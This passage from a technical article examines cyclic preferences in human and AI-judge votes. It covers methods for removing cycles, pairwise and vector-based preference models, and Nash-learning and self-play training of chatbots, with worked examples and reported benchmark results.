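The fit also uses only the number of wins on each pair and ignores who cast the votes, so the 59% is a share of votes and does not show that 59% of people hold that view. Very different sets of rankings can produce the same win rates, as in the two populations Haghtalab and colleagues constructed. The split into 59%, 26% and 15% depends on assuming that each ranking follows the Bradley-Terry formula with some coin tosses mixed in.

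### How to remove cycles from votes

Other researchers treat cycles as errors and remove them before using the votes. Yu and colleagues suspect that judges learn to vote in cycles from low-quality training votes, such as votes between two almost equally good answers.

The usual method represents the votes as a graph in which each answer is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each majority vote to the loser. The votes fit a ranking if the graph has no cycles, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. To remove cycles, a researcher gives each arrow a weight, such as the winning margin, and deletes the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle.

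For the ten voters, A beats B by 8 votes to 2, while B beats C and C beats A by 6 to 4. Deleting either of the two narrow majorities breaks the cycle while overruling the fewest voters. Deleting C over A gives the ranking A, B, C, and deleting B over C gives C, A, B. Either deletion overrules six of the ten voters, so the choice between A and C for first place is arbitrary.

Finding the smallest repair becomes very slow with many answers, so Hu and colleagues use an approximation. Yu and colleagues use a simpler method. They rank the answers within each cyclical group by number of wins and keep only the votes that agree with that ranking. In a cycle of three, every answer has one win, so all three tie and the method removes every vote in the cycle. It removed about 20% of the votes across their data.

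Skywork-Reward-V2 dealt with doubtful votes one pair at a time. In the first stage, people verified a set of votes under a strict protocol. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, and had language models vote on them using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, they kept a pair without a new vote if the reward model was confident that the recorded winner was better. They also used agreement with reward models to select from the remaining data. They kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

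This procedure also tends to break cycles. A reward model with one score per answer cannot match every vote in a cycle, so at least one vote will look doubtful. The filter cannot distinguish a mistaken vote from one that is part of a real cyclical preference.

### What happened to accuracy

Yu and colleagues trained a small judge, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on votes by Qwen2.5-Max. Removing cyclical votes from the training data lowered the share of answers in cyclical groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth of the votes had little effect, so the improvement depended on which votes they removed.

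Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions in a test of 650. Yu and colleagues did not report agreement with people for random removal. Qwen2.5-Max itself voted in cycles more often than the small judge trained on the cleaned votes, yet it agreed with people more often, at 68.9%, so more consistent votes are not necessarily closer to human ones.

Gupta and Kumar also found no clear benefit from removing cycles. They ranked the eight summarisation systems by coherence, once by win rate and once after deleting the smallest set of cyclical votes, and compared both rankings with human ratings. Deleting the votes made one more of the 28 pairs of systems match the human order for one judge, made one fewer match for another, and made no difference for the other two.

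The best evidence for removing cycles comes from Hu and colleagues, because some of their tasks have answers that a computer can check. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each problem, and AI judges voted on which to submit. When Qwen2-72B was also the judge, removing cycles raised the share of correct programs on the HumanEval benchmark from 61.0% to 68.9%. The gains on two sets of mathematics problems were 1 percentage point or less.

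Hu and colleagues also combined the votes of three smaller judges:

| Way of choosing the answer | HumanEval | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes in pairwise comparisons | 66.2% | 53.7% |
| Combined graph, cycles kept | 69.3% | 54.9% |
| Combined graph, cycles removed | 70.7% | 56.1% |

Choosing the answer with the most votes is the Borda count, so removing cycles did better than Borda here. Removing cycles can be expected to help somewhat when answers are either right or wrong, because a cycle containing both kinds must include at least one mistaken vote for a wrong answer over a right one. However, the repair may delete a different vote, and this argument doesn't apply to cycles among only correct answers, or among answers that are neither right nor wrong, such as poems.

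Hu and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability. The proof assumes that a true order without cycles exists and that each judge errs independently, getting any given pair wrong less than half the time. Since the proof assumes that cycles are errors, it cannot show that they are. Its guarantee is also weak for small panels. For ten fully ranked answers and judges who are wrong on 30% of pairs, guaranteeing a 95% chance of success takes about 375 judges. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but judges trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of adding more.

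The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 based on Qwen3 scored 75.1 on a test that compares right and wrong answers, while an earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 62.5. On a test built from human votes, the newer model scored 70.6 and the earlier one 62.2. The newer model also had a different base model and far more data. Liu and colleagues report that both the quantity of data and its careful selection contributed to the results, but their finding does not separate the effect of breaking cycles from that of correcting ordinary mistakes.

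### Whether the removed votes were wrong

Removing votes can raise accuracy even when every vote reflects the voter's real preference. In the example of the ten voters, a reward model fitted to all the votes ranks the answers A, C, B and predicts 53.3% of the votes correctly. If a developer breaks the cycle by removing the comparison between A and C, the fitted ranking becomes A, B, C, and its accuracy on all the original votes, including the removed ones, is 60%.

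The removal makes the predicted probabilities worse, because the new model greatly overestimates A's chance of beating C. Its average loss on all the votes is 0.80, compared with 0.675 before the removal and 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. The new model would score higher than the old one on a benchmark that counts only correct winners, but lower on one that compares predicted and actual vote shares.

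Most benchmarks cannot reveal the problem, because they reward models for finding a ranking. Tests with one pair of answers per prompt contain no cycles, and tests in which a model picks the best of several answers assume that there is a best one. The chatbot rankings that Xu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used as references also have no cycles. If a benchmark used the majority verdict on each pair but left out the pair A and C, the ranking A, B, C would score 100%, even though six of the ten people prefer C to A.

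Tests of correctness avoid part of this difficulty because they do not depend on votes. The results of Hu and colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence that removing cycles helps find working programs. They are much weaker evidence that it helps with jokes, moral dilemmas or the tone of an answer, where majorities can form a cycle without anyone being wrong.

A direct test would collect new votes on the removed pairs. If the original vote was a random slip, the new votes should usually go the other way or split evenly, whereas a stable cycle should keep its majorities. Some of the new votes would have to come from people, because the same AI judge can repeat errors like the one about Denver. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with people on AlpacaEval's existing human votes, and did not collect human votes on the pairs they had removed.

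## Training experiments with models that can represent cycles

Researchers have built several pairwise preference models, whose predictions can form a cycle, and have used them to train chatbots.

### A network that reads both answers

The simplest design puts the prompt and both answers into one text and trains a language model to output the log-odds of a vote for the first answer. Munos and colleagues did this for summaries, with an instruction to output 1 or 2. The network scores each pair separately, so its predictions need not fit a ranking.

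A model that reads both answers together may also favor one because of its position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that shuffling the answers in the training data reduces this bias but does not remove it. A developer can remove it by running the model on both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation.

The computation also grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, because the network must process each pair separately. To compare 8 answers, a single-score model runs 8 times, while this network runs 28 times, or 56 if it processes each pair in both orders. For 100 answers, the numbers are 100, 4,950 and 9,900.

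### Comparing vectors instead of scores

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues reads each answer only once. Its network gives each answer a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a short formula compares the vectors. In the simplest version, answer A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, answer B has b₁ and b₂, and

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

In matrix notation, the formula multiplies the two vectors by a skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Swapping A and B therefore changes only the sign of the log-odds, which rules out position bias.

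If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If both numbers vary, we can picture the vectors as arrows from the centre of a circle. For arrows of length 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from A counterclockwise to B, so an answer beats every answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Rock-paper-scissors fits if the three arrows are a third of a turn apart:

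| Move | Vector | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | (1, 0) | Rock |
| Rock | (−0.5, 0.87) | Scissors |
| Scissors | (−0.5, −0.87) | Paper |

For paper against rock, the formula gives log-odds of 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, or a 70% chance of winning. The other two wins have the same log-odds. Zhang and colleagues divide the log-odds by 0.1 during training, which raises the chance to 99.98%.

Vectors with four, six or eight numbers work like two, three or four such circles whose log-odds are added together. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per answer can reproduce any set of win rates among n answers, as long as no vote is unanimous. In their construction, half of the vector identifies the answer and the other half lists its log-odds against each of the others, divided by two. This is a lookup table, but a trained network has to compute the vector from the answer's text, and the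 versions they tested use at most eight numbers.

To keep training stable, the model also gives every vector length 1 and learns one shared multiplier per prompt. This makes the version with two numbers per answer less flexible. In the earlier example with ten voters, the log-odds around the cycle are 1.386, 0.405 and 0.405. Two numbers per answer can match them only if the vectors can have different lengths. With equal lengths, when two of the log-odds in a cycle are equal, the third can be at most twice as large.

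### Adding the score back

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model of Huang and colleagues adds an ordinary score r to the comparison of vectors:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + λ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁),

where λ is the multiplier for the prompt. With the score part and circular part calculated earlier, this model fits the ten voters exactly. It can use arrows of length 1, a third of a turn apart, with a λ of 0.845.

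Huang and colleagues added the score because a set of answers can contain a cycle and also an answer that beats everything in it. The General Preference Model cannot represent this with two numbers per answer. The vectors of the answers in the cycle point in all directions around a circle, while an answer beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it. Adding a second circle, which takes two more numbers per answer, can solve the problem, and so can giving the winning answer a high enough score. Huang and colleagues also argue that however many numbers each vector has, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner. Their proof is less convincing, because it fixes the vectors of the answers in the cycle in advance. In their example, other vectors would produce the same win rates and allow an overall winner.

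### Cycles built from ratings

To test whether their model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built data sets of cyclic preferences. They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that an AI judge had rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt where, for example, A scored higher than B on honesty, B scored higher than C on truthfulness, and C scored higher than A on helpfulness. They then recorded votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

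The cycle appears only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. Each criterion alone gives a ranking, possibly with ties, so a single-score model that received the criterion as part of its input could fit every vote. No person cast these votes, and the four data sets are small, with 216 to 363 cases each.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. The Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the votes correctly, and the General Preference Model predicted 100% in all four sets. A single-score model cannot exceed 66.7% here, because a ranking can fit at most two of the three votes in a cycle. The result shows that the General Preference Model can store cycles, but it is weak evidence that the model would predict a cycle among new answers, because the researchers trained it for 50 passes and tested it on different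 pairs from the same data set.

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples meant to show that cycles occur when the criteria stay the same. In one, three answers (A, B and C) describe an arts centre in Mississippi, and A is supposed to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. But the ratings on the four criteria total 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, and C scores higher than B on three of the four. The only support for B over C is the suggestion that some evaluators would prefer B because it discusses the right institution.

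Huang and colleagues extended the data sets with a fourth answer that was rated higher than the other three on every criterion. Of the six pairs, three involved the best answer and three formed the cycle. The models first learned which answer was best, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer, and ended with higher accuracy. The General Preference Model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

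### Cycles or extra capacity

Gains on ordinary benchmarks are much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same roughly 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four answers.

| Average score | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
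| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the General Preference Model did no better than Bradley-Terry, and the hybrid led by 0.85 points. Huang and colleagues highlight the part of the benchmark where prompts have several equally good answers. The hybrid scored 74.51% there and Bradley-Terry 73.53%, a difference of one prompt out of 102. In mathematics, the hybrid scored 4.4 points lower than Bradley-Terry.

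A test with correct answers has no cycles to predict, so the ability to represent cycles could help only indirectly. If the training votes contain cycles, for example, the circular term might absorb them and leave the score less distorted. But the hybrid also differs from Bradley-Terry in ways unrelated to cycles, such as a multiplier that lets it make more confident predictions on some prompts than on others. When Huang and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a constant in the smaller Gemma-based hybrid, the average fell from 57.63 to 56.49. This removed about two thirds of the lead over Bradley-Terry, although the model could still represent cycles.

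The same change raised the larger Llama-based hybrid's average by 0.37 points. Letting its vectors vary in length raised the average by 0.58, to 71.25, the best result. So design details matter about as much as the circular term seems to.

The circular term may also capture part of an ordinary ranking, as Huang and colleagues accept. It is purely circular only if the vectors average to zero, so that an answer's wins and losses cancel. In the smaller Gemma-based hybrid, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half as long as the individual vectors.

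An earlier result from Zhang and colleagues looked stronger. On the first version of RewardBench, Gemma-2B averaged 74.85 as a Bradley-Terry model and 82.29 as a General Preference Model, a gain of 7.44 points. When Huang and colleagues trained the models again, the gain was 1.23 points. The General Preference Model scored about the same as it originally had with vectors of the same size, but the Bradley-Terry model scored 79.76, almost 5 points higher than before. Most of the original gain therefore came from a weak baseline.

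A better control would be a single-score model with the same multiplier and a similar number of extra parameters. Testing on human votes would also help. On Chatbot Arena, which collects such votes, a general preference model barely improved predictions.

### What to answer when every answer loses to another

Predicting cyclical votes perfectly doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give. Among the ten voters, A beats B with 80% of votes, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%. Training against the fitted scores pushes the chatbot towards A, but a majority prefers a different answer no matter which one the chatbot always gives.

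Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues first published in 2023, lets the chatbot randomise. It treats training as a game in which two chatbots compete to give the answer that wins the vote. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither chatbot can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Since both have the same options, the equilibrium mix of answers wins at least half the votes, on average, against any rival.

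To find the mix for the ten voters, write a, b and c for the shares of A, B and C. A rival could always give A, always give B or always give C. The mix's average win rate exceeds 50% by

- 0.1c − 0.3b against A,
- 0.3a − 0.1c against B,
- 0.1b − 0.1a against C.

None of these can be negative, so c must be at least 3b and at most 3a, and a must be at most b. All three conditions hold only if a = b and c = 3a, so the mix is 20% A, 20% B and 60% C.

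C gets the largest share although A has the best average win rate. C is the only answer that beats A, and the mix must include enough C to win at least half the votes against a rival that always gives A. If A's share of votes against B rose from 80% to 90%, A's share of the mix would fall to 16.7% and C's would rise to 66.7%. A developer may find it hard to defend a method that gives an answer less often because more people prefer it.

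### When the mix is a single answer

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of answers is tied and the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot is negligible, the solution is to always give one answer exactly when there is a majority winner. A chatbot that always gives the majority winner gets at least half the votes against any rival, and a chatbot that sometimes gives another answer loses to it on average. Conversely, if always giving one answer is a solution, no other answer beats it, and since there are no ties, it is the majority winner.

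In the earlier example with five voters, Nash learning therefore always gives A, while the fitted score ranks B first. Nash learning also gives the majority winner when the answers below it form a cycle. Adding rewordings of B can change which answer has the highest fitted score, but Nash learning still gives A because A beats each rewording.

When there is no majority winner, the mix contains at least three answers. They all come from the top level, which is the smallest group whose members beat every answer outside it, but the mix can leave out some members of that group. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four answers form a cycle, but the mix consists of three of them in equal shares. The fourth gets only 44% of the votes against that mix.

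Liu and colleagues see mixed answers as a way to preserve minority preferences, but how often an answer appears does not match how many people prefer it. If A beats every rival with 51% of the votes, the chatbot always gives A, whatever the other 49% want. In the ten-voter example, four voters rank A first, four rank C first and two rank B first, but the chatbot gives C three times as often as A. A developer who wants answers to represent groups in proportion to their size needs a different method.

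### From the game to a training method

A chatbot can't list every possible answer and solve for the mix, so researchers approximate it in rounds. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the method Huang and colleagues used, the chatbot writes five answers to each prompt. A preference model estimates each answer's average win rate against the chatbot's own current answers. Training then aims for

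new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × average win rate),

where η sets the size of the step. A fixed reward model gives an answer the same score throughout. Here an answer's value changes as the chatbot's other answers change. With the ten voters' true win rates and η = 10, the shares develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
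| 2 | 58% | 3% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 1% | 60% |

The first round favours A, the Borda winner. Once A is common, C's advantage over A counts for more, and C overtakes A. Later B recovers because it beats C. The shares keep circling around the Nash mix.

The guarantees proved by Zhang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues therefore apply to the average of the chatbots from all the rounds. Its worst possible loss against a rival shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. The researchers ran three rounds in their experiments and tested the chatbot from each round separately, so the guarantees do not cover those chatbots.

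More than two rounds may be unnecessary if cycles are weak. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a similar procedure for preferences that are almost transitive. They prove that the first round gives nearly the same result as training on a reward equal to an answer's average advantage over the original chatbot's answers. The second round adds most of the effect of the cycles, so a developer could stop there. The proof does not cover strong cycles like the ten voters'.

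### Results from trained chatbots

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using win rates in some runs and log-odds in others. They compared its answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo also served as the judge. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length.

| Preference model and training signal | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, General Preference Model | Length-corrected, Bradley-Terry | Length-corrected, General Preference Model |
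|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, win rates | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| 2B, log-odds | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% |
| 8B, win rates | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| 8B, log-odds | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% |

In all four comparisons, the chatbot trained with the General Preference Model had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-corrected one. Its answers were 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may reward thorough answers more, but the results fit equally well with a chatbot that learned to write longer answers.

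The hybrid model did somewhat better with preference models based on Gemma-2B, but not with those based on Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and one human annotator agreed with it on 88% of 500 pairs. After three rounds of SPPO, the length-corrected win rates with Gemma-2B were 40.08% for Bradley-Terry, 40.25% for the General Preference Model and 43.00% for the hybrid. With Llama-3.1-8B, they were 40.56%, 41.14% and 40.62%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.7 points.

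Huang and colleagues got their best results by changing the balance between the hybrid's two parts from round to round. In round t, they multiplied the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the circular part by 1 − 1/√t, so the circular part had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. This schedule raised the length-corrected win rate to 44.75% with the Gemma-based model and to 41.90% with the Llama-based one. The opposite schedule, which began with the circular part alone, reached only 38.66% with the Llama-based model.

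A stronger version of the schedule gave the circular part a negative weight in every round, which reversed its predictions. The chatbot still reached 40.15%, compared with 40.62% when both parts had their normal weight. That schedule also strengthened the score part, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the circular part. Even so, the result suggests that the circular part doesn't contribute much to the chatbot's quality.

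*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, also starting from Llama-3-8B. The model trained with a General Preference Model reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry scores. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens rather than 1,893.

Their method has the chatbot write eight answers to each prompt, then calculates each answer's average log-odds against the other seven, separately for each of three circles. It rescales these averages so that all the circles have the same spread, then adds up the three for each answer. If one circle starts to account for too much of the variation, the method lowers its weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Umer and colleagues credit the gain to these steps, which make it harder for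 the chatbot to raise its reward by improving one aspect of its answers at the expense of the rest.

The paper's comparisons support this explanation. A version with one circle, which can already represent rock-paper-scissors, reached only 44.21%. Rescaling all the circles together instead of separately lowered the result by about 4 points, and turning off weight adjustment lowered it by 3.67. Additional circles allow more complicated cycles, so the comparisons don't rule out some benefit from cycles. But the method averages each answer's results within its group of eight, and in an even cycle those averages are all zero.

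AlpacaEval is also a poor test of Nash learning itself, because it uses a single fixed opponent and the Nash mix is meant to do well against every opponent. For example, against a chatbot that always gives A, the ten voters' Nash mix wins 50% of votes, while a chatbot that always gives C wins 60%.

### Whether a chatbot should randomise

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it prepares the chatbot for the worst possible opponent. A chatbot answering a question usually has no such opponent. They propose choosing answers with a random walk instead. The walk moves from the current answer x to an answer y with probability proportional to the original chatbot's probability of y times exp(U), where U measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The chatbot gives each answer as often as the walk visits it in the long run.

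If U is the log-odds and the original chatbot gives all three answers equally often, the walk for the ten voters settles at 39% A, 25% B and 36% C. A comes first, whereas the Nash mix gives most weight to C. This is partly because the walk stays closer to the original chatbot, and partly because the two methods serve different purposes. A developer cannot choose between them from the win rates alone.

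Both methods sometimes give an answer that most people like less than another available one. Under the Nash mix, one request in five gets B, although eight of the ten people prefer A to B. The mix does well on average over many requests, but a person who asks once sees only one answer. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and one person who asks twice may think the chatbot has changed its mind. This variation may be welcome in a poem or a joke but unwelcome in answers to medical or legal questions.

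None of the benchmarks in these experiments measures whether users want randomised answers. When a cycle comes from groups with different tastes, a chatbot that knows or asks what the user wants can give each group its favourite without randomising. Among the ten voters, this would give everyone their first choice, while the Nash mix gives a voter their first choice on only 36% of requests on average.
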